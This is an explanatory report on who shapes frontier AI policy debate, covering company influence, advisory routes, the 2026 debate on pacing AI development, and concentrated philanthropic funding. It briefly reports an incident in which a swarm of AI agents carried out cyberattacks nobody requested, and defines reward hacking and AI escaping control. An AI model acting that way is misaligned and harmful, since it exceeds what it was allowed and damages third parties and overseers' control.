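# Intellectual diversity in the debate on frontier AI, and the funding outside voices need to influence policy

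## Who speaks about frontier AI, and how their advice reaches governments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of firms, called frontier companies, train these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments have begun to write rules for the systems, but the legislators and officials who write them rarely have the time or technical staff to study the systems themselves, so they rely on advice. A small number of companies, donors and writers supply much of this advice, and people who follow the field disagree about why that is and whether it does harm.

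The US Congress has little in-house knowledge to draw on. Professional staff on House committees do most of the detailed work on legislation. The committees employed 1,947 people in 1994 and 1,170 in 2023, according to official figures cited by Lenhart (2026) in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*. Nearly all of the fall came in 1995, when a new Republican majority kept a promise to cut committee staff by a third. In the same year, Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had written technical studies for members. A new bill would revive the office, as Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*.

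Those staff counts cover every subject, not just technology. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is…*, found that no House member's own office appears to employ anyone who works only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting for what looks like the first such position.

### The speakers

The frontier companies know their own systems better than anyone outside does, and they stand to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on the rules, though they do not all want the same ones. When the White House asked for views on AI policy in early 2025, OpenAI urged the federal government to override state AI laws, while Anthropic asked it to require tests of models whose capabilities bear on national security. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) compared the submissions and found little advocacy for safety among large technology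 firms, with Anthropic the notable exception.

Evaluators are organisations outside a frontier company that test its models or review its safety practices. METR, a non-profit, is one, and the UK AI Security Institute does similar work inside government. University groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Think tanks aim their research more directly at policy. One of them, GovAI, began at Yale in 2016, has recently opened a permanent office in Washington, and hopes to expand its US policy team from five researchers to dozens (GovAI, 2026).

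Advocacy groups argue for a cause or a constituency. The Electronic Frontier Foundation campaigns for civil liberties online, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wants AI systems audited for bias. The tech industry has its own advocacy groups, such as Chamber of Progress. Specialist journalists write for outlets like *Transformer*, which covers the politics of AI, and *Tech Policy Press*, which also runs a podcast.

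Other people publish on their own account in newsletters, podcasts and forum posts, and some of them have a good deal of influence. *Dean W. Ball* (2025), a Federalist Society speaker profile, lists Ball as the writer of the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, a fellow at a think tank, and a former senior adviser on AI in the White House science office. A lot of new research on AI risk appears on the web forum LessWrong before it appears in any journal.

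As Ball's career suggests, the categories overlap. Carvão is a fellow at Harvard, so his paper counts as university work, but he is also a former IBM executive and a venture capital investor, as the paper discloses. A speaker's category is therefore only a partial guide to what they know and who pays for their work.

### Two communities and a movement

Many of these speakers belong to, or get sorted into, one of two communities. The AI safety community consists of researchers, donors and organisations concerned mainly with severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more capable than people might escape control and end humanity. Later researchers turned this worry into engineering problems such as "reward hacking", in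 which a system scores well in training without doing what its designers wanted.

The AI ethics community consists of researchers and organisations concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI, such as hiring tools that mark down women and wrongful arrests caused by false facial recognition matches. Its members draw more on law and the social sciences than safety researchers do. They are more likely to ask whose goal an AI system was given, while safety researchers tend to ask whether the system will pursue that goal.

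Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, was an early source of money and people for AI safety. Many people now work on AI safety without belonging to the movement. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the ideas of effective altruism and AI safety spread together through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. An abstract from Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP) adds that members of the AI safety community now work across industry, academia and policy organisations, which keeps their views in circulation. This is a plausible explanation of how the community continues to be heard, but it doesn't measure how much its views influence officials.

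The AI ethics and AI safety communities publish in different places. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) could collect AI ethics papers from two established conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety alone, so they had to gather much of that literature from the websites of companies, institutes and individual researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building an intellectual world outside the universities, AI safety researchers escaped academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that tension between the two communities affects which risks governments prioritize and which they sideline.

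Neither "AI safety" nor "AI ethics" has a settled meaning. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining AI safety as any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include most of AI ethics. They find this definition appealing, but it doesn't match how AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Some groups also fit neither community. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) list open-source developers, security professionals, venture capitalists and libertarians among them.

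### The routes

A written consultation is the most open way in. The government publishes a question and anyone may answer. The White House consultation of 2025 ran from 6 February to 15 March and drew 10,068 published comments. Carvão and colleagues used a language model to sort them, then corrected some errors by hand:

| Sender | Comments |
| --- | --- |
| Large technology companies | 16 |
| Smaller technology companies and venture capital firms | 249 |
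| Civil society | 9,318 |
| Set aside as unserious, off-topic or too vague | 485 |

"Civil society" here includes private individuals, universities, trade associations, and companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase. The table shows who wrote in, but not whom the officials listened to.

Legislatures also take testimony, in which witnesses answer questions at a hearing, usually in public. How much a hearing achieves depends on the preparation. Lenhart, who worked in Congress from 2020 to 2023, describes an inquiry into competition among Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook. Over 16 months, the committee's staff collected nearly 1.3 million documents, took submissions from 60 antitrust experts and interviewed more than 240 other people. At the hearing in July 2020, she recalls, the detail of the questions caught the chief executives off guard. She thinks such work has become rare because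 there are too few staff to do it. A committee looking into frontier AI would also face that shortage.

Private briefings leave much less of a public record. A researcher or a company's policy staff meet an official or an aide to explain a risk or argue for a clause, and nobody publishes a transcript. Irwin reports that House members mostly get technical knowledge from committee staff, and aides in each member's own office adapt it to that member's priorities. An outsider who persuades one committee aide may therefore reach a dozen members indirectly. The majority party hires most of the committee staff, so many of the people worth briefing will change when Democrats take over the House in January 2027.

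Some advisers go further and help draft bills. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. His article is an opinion piece, but *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) also found the company on the defensive. Lenhart says that lobbyists often heavily influence bills, or even write them, but it was unusual for the public to see this one while it was still a draft. Groups other than companies also offer this kind of help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) describes a group that works to turn ideas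 into workable policy, for instance on how government should evaluate the models it uses.

An organisation can also supply staff. The Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. According to Binghamton University's recruiting notice, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon pays the salary, $130,000 for an ordinary fellow and more for a senior one, and the host organisation directs the work. Past hosts include the Department of Commerce and the Senate Commerce Committee. More than 90% of former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, according to the notice, so a placement can have effects long after it ends. The offer is attractive to an office that can't afford a specialist, and it gives whoever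 selects the fellows some say over who fills that role.

Governments sometimes ask a panel of experts for a report. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, did so before the state settled its approach to frontier AI, and the panel produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025). Of the 23 leaders, writers and advisers the report lists, 14 were at Stanford, five at Berkeley and four at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank (one of the four was also at Harvard). None is listed as an employee of a frontier company. Panels like this carry weight because the government asked for their advice, so its choice of experts matters a great deal.

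Finally, officials read the press. Two days after the November elections, Dille (2026) reported Chamber of Progress's hopes for the new Congress in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, published by an outlet that covers technology in the federal government. Coverage can also influence others who advise governments. Four days after *Politico* published Anthropic's draft bill, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of it.

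### What "diversity" can mean

People who complain that the debate on frontier AI lacks diversity may mean any of four things: the speakers' sex, race, class, nationality or politics; their disciplines, if computer scientists crowd out lawyers and historians; their sources of funding; or their perspectives.

A perspective is a combination of premises, methods and priorities from which someone reaches conclusions about AI. People with different perspectives can reach the same conclusion. Two people may both want mandatory testing of frontier models, one because she expects a future system to escape human control, the other because he has seen biased software deny people loans. They would probably disagree about what the tests should look for. Bristow and colleagues note that the safety and ethics communities support many of the same proposals.

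A group can be varied in one of these senses and uniform in another. Horizon's fellows have included engineers, data scientists, historians, lawyers and doctors, a wide range of disciplines for any policy programme, but Horizon pays all their salaries during their placements. Neither their mix of disciplines nor their shared source of income settles whether they think alike.

Critics often shift from one sense of diversity to another. Bristow and colleagues record a common charge from the ethics side that AI safety researchers are mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds and so miss harms that fall on other people. This charge infers the researchers' perspectives from their backgrounds. The inference may be right, since people's experiences affect what they notice, but it needs its own evidence. The same paper gives a reason for caution, which is that the political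 left and right, and many demographic groups, each include people who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it.

### Independence, neutrality and expertise

Independence is the freedom to choose questions and publish findings without fear of losing money, access or a career. Neutrality means not taking a side, and expertise means knowing the subject. People often have one of these without another, though those who ask for "independent experts" tend to conflate them. A civil rights campaigner with secure funding can be fully independent and openly partisan. An engineer at a frontier company may understand a model's weaknesses better than anyone outside, but be unable to publish anything about them without the employer's consent. A Horizon fellow may know a great deal about AI, but once the fellow is placed, the host decides what they work on.

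An evaluator that takes no money from a frontier AI company may still need the company's permission to test its models, and may hesitate to publish something that would end that access. In this report, an outside analyst is a person or small group that studies frontier AI or its policy and is neither employed by a frontier company nor dependent on one dominant donor. Such analysts supply a small part of the advice that governments hear.

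There are four main explanations for this concentration. The first is that frontier companies control the models, the data and many of the best jobs, so they largely decide what anyone else can find out and which questions seem worth asking. The second is that a small network of philanthropists pays for many of the research groups, fellowships and publications, and people whose views the network doesn't share struggle to get started. The third is that journalists, officials and readers turn to names they already know, so people who become known early keep getting more attention, even if nobody plans it. The fourth is that people who study the same facts carefully often come to agree and work together, so some of the concentration may be what one would expect in a field that is learning.

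## The view that AI companies set the terms of debate

Critics of the industry argue that frontier companies can decide what everyone else debates because of their knowledge of their own systems and the money that comes with it.

Sarah Myers West set out this case in early 2024 in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*. She is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. She argued that a handful of firms hold the cloud infrastructure, data and labour that large AI systems need, and that they have steered AI research for over a decade. In her account, they increasingly define "the career incentives in AI research", what earns prestige at the main conferences, and what counts as the leading edge. Because governments haven't coordinated their rules, companies have also created their own forums for setting standards, where much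 of the industry's governance now happens. She thinks regulators could still change this.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about scientific evidence. Officials should restrict a product when they have clear evidence that it does harm, but the social media and AI companies that would lose from such evidence also produce and control the data. Climate scientists could measure the temperature without an oil company's permission, whereas researchers studying a chatbot's effects on its users have to ask the company that runs it for data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues stress that companies can exploit this position without committing fraud. Most of their examples come from social media, so their case about frontier AI rests partly on analogy.

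### How companies can influence the debate

AI companies set the terms of debate most directly by controlling access to information. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only the companies can see: logs of how people use a model, reports of safety incidents, fine-tuning data and the results of internal tests. Outsiders often learn about such things only when a company chooses to tell them. For example, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay in the company's training in a November 2026 essay.

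The history of social media research suggests that companies can use this control to withhold findings and cut off researchers' access to data. Four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its virtual reality products. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Most platforms let researchers collect data automatically in the mid-2010s but later cut them off, and X told some researchers to delete what they had or pay $42,000 a month. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that the fear of losing access may also discourage researchers from publishing. When Meta worked with academics on the 2020 US election, every experiment needed the company's approval, an arrangement the project's independent observer called "independence by permission".

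Access also gives a company some say over how researchers measure harm. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted results that had up to a 10% probability of arising by chance if there was no real effect. The 2020 election project, which looked for harms, used a stricter test. It found 2.6% fewer votes for Trump after people left the platform. The uncorrected probability was 1.5%, but correcting for the number of outcomes raised it to 7.6%, and the researchers counted the result as not significant. It would have passed the threshold used for benefits. The correction is normal practice, so the comparison isn't evidence of bad faith, but it shows that whether a result counts as significant can depend on choices few readers notice.

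Computing power is harder to share than data. Anthropic told the White House in 2025 that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. In the same consultation, according to Carvão and colleagues, Microsoft put its spending on American AI infrastructure that year at over $50 billion. No university can afford anything like this, so academics can study the models that companies release but can't train a rival frontier model to test whether a different method would have been safer.

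Salaries draw people towards the AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that someone doing similar work for an outside evaluator at a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to the company. Hiring can also spread a company's ideas to its competitors. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that he asks recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. He presents this as a way to raise standards across the industry, and it may well do that, but his account also describes a leading company changing its rivals' priorities.

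Research grants shape the debate more slowly. A company can influence findings by choosing which scientists to fund, without telling them what to find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". The company picks people whose honest views and usual methods already suit it, and the money helps them publish, win promotion and eventually review other people's work. Drug companies once funded researchers whose methods tended to show that certain heart drugs were safe, and these researchers often rose to prominence as a result.

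Readers can't allow for such ties if they don't know about them. Meta's research blog lists more than 1,000 people who received its grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's money. Comparing people with papers doesn't give a rate of non-disclosure, but 472 is low because most researchers publish more than one paper. Companies' wealth can also reach researchers through charities.

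Companies also try to influence politicians directly. They lobby and draft bills, and they and their leaders now spend heavily on elections. Transformer reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a rival network, Leading the Future, which backs candidates friendlier to the industry. Chief executives can also count on press attention that few outside analysts could expect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 38-page essay on the dangers of AI to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) before he published it in January 2026, and the column presented it as a warning to the world.

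Finally, people move between companies and government. Matt Clifford, who had advised the British prime minister on AI and written the government's plan for adopting it, moved to Anthropic in September 2026. Such a hire brings a company contacts and knowledge of how officials think. Critics also worry that officials who hope for such a job will treat the companies leniently while in office, but one person's move is no evidence that this happens.

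### Which risks company researchers study

If companies set the research agenda to suit themselves, their papers should neglect subjects that could embarrass them. To test this, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and effects of AI. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they split the credit among the institutions.

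Only 4% of the company papers dealt with these high-risk subjects, but the figure for universities was just 6%. The totals hide some larger differences. The table gives the number of papers per 1,000, worked out from the counts that Strauss and colleagues published:

| Subject | Universities | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical settings | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
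| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4 | 5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies published on accuracy about twice as often as universities did, and on misinformation and medical settings less than half as often. This fits the idea that commercial interests guide their choices, since customers notice when a model makes things up. But the two groups differed little on half of the subjects, and Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them. Direct company control can't explain why university researchers neglected these subjects too. Strauss and colleagues' explanation is that academics lack the data. That is plausible for addiction, but less so for disclosure and auditing, where researchers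 can learn a lot from public documents.

The search counted a paper as medical only if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so it probably missed many medical papers. It also covered only what the companies chose to publish, and they may have studied these risks privately.

The companies produced fewer papers than the universities but received more citations. After adjustment for shared authorship, the companies had 1,527 papers, which other researchers cited about 120,000 times, and the universities had 3,578, which were cited about 79,000 times. Google DeepMind had more citations than the top four universities combined. A subject that the companies take up is therefore likely to get attention elsewhere. The companies probably have some of this influence because they built the systems that other researchers want to study.

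Strauss and colleagues think that commerce and a philosophy emphasising unlikely but catastrophic risks have both drawn company researchers away from everyday harms. They trace that philosophy partly to academics such as Nick Bostrom at Oxford. If they are right, outsiders helped set the companies' agenda before the companies influenced others. The companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for the universities.

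### The debate on slowing AI

The 2026 argument over whether to slow AI development shows in more detail how a company can shape a debate. The idea of slowing down was already familiar. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands of people signed, but no frontier company paused.

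On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The same summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Amodei joined the debate in mid-September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the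 first of these. Amodei used the employees' phrase and linked to their website.

He was less sympathetic to the 2023 proposal, which he said "made little sense back then". He argued that the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, so nobody would have known what to do with the extra time.

Karpf notes that two of Amodei's competitors, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk, replied favourably, and Axios later reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also backed the call. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described a rare moment of agreement among the major companies. According to Amodei, the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence then advocated steps similar to his first.

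His second essay, in November, outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. He still rejected a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

Critics attacked the plans from opposite directions. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November proposals "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to steer its own rules or regulators. Karpf had raised a related objection to the September essay, but he wants the government to do more. He believes Amodei is sincere but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make competitors do the kinds of testing it already does. As an alternative, he cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said the commission could be much more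 aggressive in holding companies liable for the harm their products cause. Her suggestion wouldn't require a new framework designed with the industry's help.

The essays changed the form of the debate more clearly than its subject. People had been arguing about a slowdown for three years, but critics were now discussing Amodei's version of it, in which training continues and outside evaluators are the first step. Even independent writers worked from his five principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gave each one its own heading, but complained that Amodei doesn't really argue for his starting claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

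It is hard to say how much of the attention was due to Amodei. A proposal to slow down may have become respectable only when a leading company adopted it. Or people may have changed their minds because AI was advancing faster and the attacks by OpenAI's agents had made the danger concrete. In either case, the debate would have taken off in the second half of 2026. The employees' letter came about six weeks before Amodei's essay, so he didn't start this round of the debate. But its signatories also worked for AI companies, so the letter is weak evidence that outsiders can set the agenda.

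### When companies and their staff disagree

The best reply to the critics is that the companies often publicly support different policies. Carvão and colleagues looked for a common industry position in the 2025 White House consultation. They read 45 of the submissions closely and concluded that the industry "does not speak with one voice". For example, IBM and Meta argued for openly released models, while Anthropic wanted to restrict exports of some models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Venture capital firms were more hostile to regulation than companies like Microsoft.

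The companies' submissions still had a lot in common. Almost all of them wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI, most favoured light regulation, and many wanted federal law to override state laws. They rarely mentioned discrimination or equity, which were central concerns for the civil rights groups that replied. In this case, though, the government had set much of the agenda. The White House had asked for comments on a plan to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and any company that wanted a friendly hearing had good reason to focus on that. The submissions therefore don't prove that companies keep some subjects out of the debate.

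Employees also disagree with their employers. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, analysed federal records of political donations from January 2025 to June 2026 for the news site Mission Local. Much of the money went to the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores was running. As a state legislator, Bores had championed a law imposing safety and reporting requirements on frontier companies.

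At Anthropic, staff and management were on the same side. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a committee that backed Bores, and five employees together gave it another $2.2 million. At OpenAI they were opposed. Leading the Future, the network that Brockman helped to fund, worked against Bores, while the employees who gave most supported him:

| Donors at OpenAI | Recipient | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
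| Greg Brockman and his wife | Leading the Future and a pro-Trump fund | $50 million |
| Two employees | Guardrails Alliance, which supported Bores | $205,000 |
| One employee | Dream NYC, which supported Bores | $200,000 |
| 17 employees | Scott Wiener, a California candidate who favours regulation | $93,000 |
| 16 employees | Alex Bores | $86,000 |

The employees' gifts in the table total about $584,000, little more than 1% of what the Brockmans gave. Some employees gave to more than one recipient, so the rows count some donors more than once, and there are too few donors to show what most employees think. Even at Anthropic, only about 70 people made the 302 donations that Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted by the end of March 2026.

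Staff have other ways to object. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe a dispute that Brockman lost. Employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic when it fought the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, had resigned over OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon.

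People disagree so openly about AI that it is hard to believe the companies control their conclusions. The companies could still control which questions people discuss and which answers they choose between. The Manhattan primary offers some support for this. One of Bores's opponents called the race a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, June 2026). Bores replied that it was a contest between ideologies, and the donations from OpenAI's staff suggest he had a point. But a rival company's chief executive was also funding the side those employees backed.

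Groups on the two sides had spent $27 million (Fortune, 2026), but voters chose neither side's candidate. The winner, Micah Lasher, said he wouldn't take his cues from either company on "our kids, our jobs, our environment". Outsiders had also raised such subjects in the White House consultation. Carvão and colleagues describe 463 responses from civil society that mostly condemned AI companies for using creative work without permission, and they report that many respondents feared for their jobs.

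AI companies probably have the most control over the agenda on questions that require their data, such as whether a chatbot's filters protect its users. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in their collection on how companies moderate and filter their models' output.

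## The view that a small network of donors sets the terms

A research group that refuses money from AI companies needs another source of funding. American federal agencies have little interest in research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Most AI safety organisations therefore turn to private donors, Transformer reports. The best known are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give largely through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

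Some critics think that these two donors and a few others with similar ideas have largely decided which organisations exist, and so whose advice governments hear. This could be true even if no donor ever told a researcher what to conclude.

### How donors can shape a field without giving orders

A new research group needs money before it has published anything, so its first donor has to judge the founders rather than their work. Most donors will prefer people whose reasoning makes sense to them, or whom a friend can vouch for. If there are only three donors and they talk to each other, one refusal may end a project whose founders could have kept trying among fifty donors with different tastes. Because the group never published anything, nobody will notice what was lost.

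Anton Leicht's history of AI safety policy groups in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* fits this pattern. In 2021 few people outside effective altruism and related circles took the subject seriously. Much of the early money came from Open Philanthropy, organisations close to it and, for a time, FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022. New staff came mostly from leading universities in English-speaking countries, often encouraged by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The same donors, with the same idea of a good organisation, decided which new ones to support.

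When an organisation did well, others copied it in new countries and policy areas. Leicht says a group usually does semi-scientific research, publicises it, and then draws on it when talking to policymakers. He thinks AI safety groups could have taken different political positions, with some on the left, some on the right, some favouring a strong state and some favouring markets. Instead, he says, each is more like the other safety groups than like anyone else in AI policy.

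Leicht calls the early period astoundingly successful and thinks the similarity grew out of a sensible strategy, not from anyone doing something wrong. He complains that outsiders now treat the groups as a single movement, so one group's mistake damages them all. His example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Only some groups put their full effort behind it, but most of the others also suffered when the governor vetoed it. Leicht also thinks scientists who work closely with campaigners are easy for opponents to dismiss as biased.

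He reconstructs events as an informed observer, without counting cases or naming founders whom the donors turned away. He blames the donors only in part. He says the movement's leaders knew each other well and its members deferred to them, so similar organisations would have emerged even with more varied funding. He sees no shortage of AI safety groups or of money for them. If he is right, a new donor who pays for more groups of the same type will change very little.

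Donors may have a longer-lasting influence when they pay for training. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists two programmes that the organisation supports. BlueDot Impact runs online courses that more than 4,500 people have taken, including some who now work at the United Nations and the large AI companies. ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS) pairs early-career researchers with mentors and reports that 80% of its former participants go on to work in AI safety and security. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and the admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. The people who choose such a programme's mentors have much influence over which problems the next generation of researchers will think important.

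One possible example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how the internal parts of a model produce its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks the field's popularity is misguided and attributes it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, gave a less pointed explanation, that academics had joined in because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. On either account, money helped the topic grow without anyone fixing the results in advance. But researchers may also have chosen it because they thought it was the best way to find out whether a model is dangerous.

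*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that people at four sites (forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prizes) build the community and produce its knowledge at the same time, so that each activity strengthens the other. The paper describes a hypothetical undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums and decides to work on risks from AI. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. Nobody pressures her, but she hears from the same circle of people at every stage.

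Donors can affect all four sites. They pay for career advice and for many of the researchers. Coefficient Giving supports Epoch AI, and both forecasters and the British government have drawn on Epoch's data on AI trends. The sponsor of a prize picks the question and the judges. In the months before FTX collapsed, its charitable arm, the Future Fund, paid for research groups, media projects and individuals. Ahmed and co-authors think these grants strengthened the community's influence on outsiders.

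Forum members also help select who takes part in the debate. The AI Alignment Forum, a more exclusive offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have earned existing members' trust, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong, and doesn't need a donor's approval to do so. Its moderators say that a professional job in alignment isn't enough.

Ahmed and co-authors deliberately studied only the AI safety community, so their paper can't show that this community is more closed than others. Economists and climate scientists also have courses, favourite journals and prizes. AI safety would be unusual if a few donors paid for most of these at once, and whether they do depends on how much of the money they supply.

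### How much of the money comes from one source

Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and that other donors could correct their blind spots. It doesn't give a percentage. As an example of a blind spot, it says it was slow to act on its view that technical safety research had become more valuable. The smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that work.

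Coefficient estimates that donors gave $9–15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety and security in 2024. Transformer found that Coefficient gave more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and about the end of 2025.

For comparison, ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced a coalition called Humanity AI in October 2025. They pledged $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects areas such as democracy, education and jobs.

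| Donors | Purpose | Period | Approximate amount per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | "Navigating transformative AI" | January 2024 to late 2025 | $105 million |
| All philanthropists | AI safety and security | 2024 | $450–750 million |
| Humanity AI | AI's effects on society | Five years from October 2025 | $100 million (pledged) |
| All philanthropists | Limiting climate change | 2023 | $9–15 billion |

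On these figures, Coefficient would supply between a seventh and a quarter of the money for AI safety. That seems low for a funder that calls its own share concentrated, and the true proportion may well be higher. The two numbers come from different counts, which may define AI safety differently. Coefficient also influences money that doesn't pass through its own accounts, because it advises more than 20 other people who give substantial sums to AI safety. An organisation with five donors may therefore owe all five grants to Coefficient's judgement.

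If Humanity AI's members keep their promise, they will spend about as much each year as Coefficient spent on AI. The donor theory therefore explains the AI safety community better than it explains the AI debate as a whole. Researchers who study discrimination or jobs can apply to other foundations, which have their own priorities.

Coefficient also gives a political reason for wanting more donors. A group's sources of money affect how officials receive its advice, so a conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Coefficient adds that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". The field's best-known funder thus accepts an important part of the critics' case, that one foundation's preferences can leave promising work unfunded. It says it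 can typically point other donors to projects 2–5 times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures funds. Coefficient said this while trying to recruit donors, but the claim implies that good applicants often go unfunded.

Many of the groups Good Ventures supports want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If a group will take no more than half its budget from the foundation, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another from the foundation. The limit makes the group less dependent on Good Ventures, but a group that can't find a second donor may have to stay small.

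### What the new AI fortunes change

These sums are small compared with what AI companies and their founders have promised to give away. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

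Anthropic separately committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October. For every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, the board may add another 2%. Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*, reported that shareholders still had to approve the plan after the listing. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5% of the company is worth $75 billion. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, gave a figure of $100 billion, assuming a valuation of $2 trillion.

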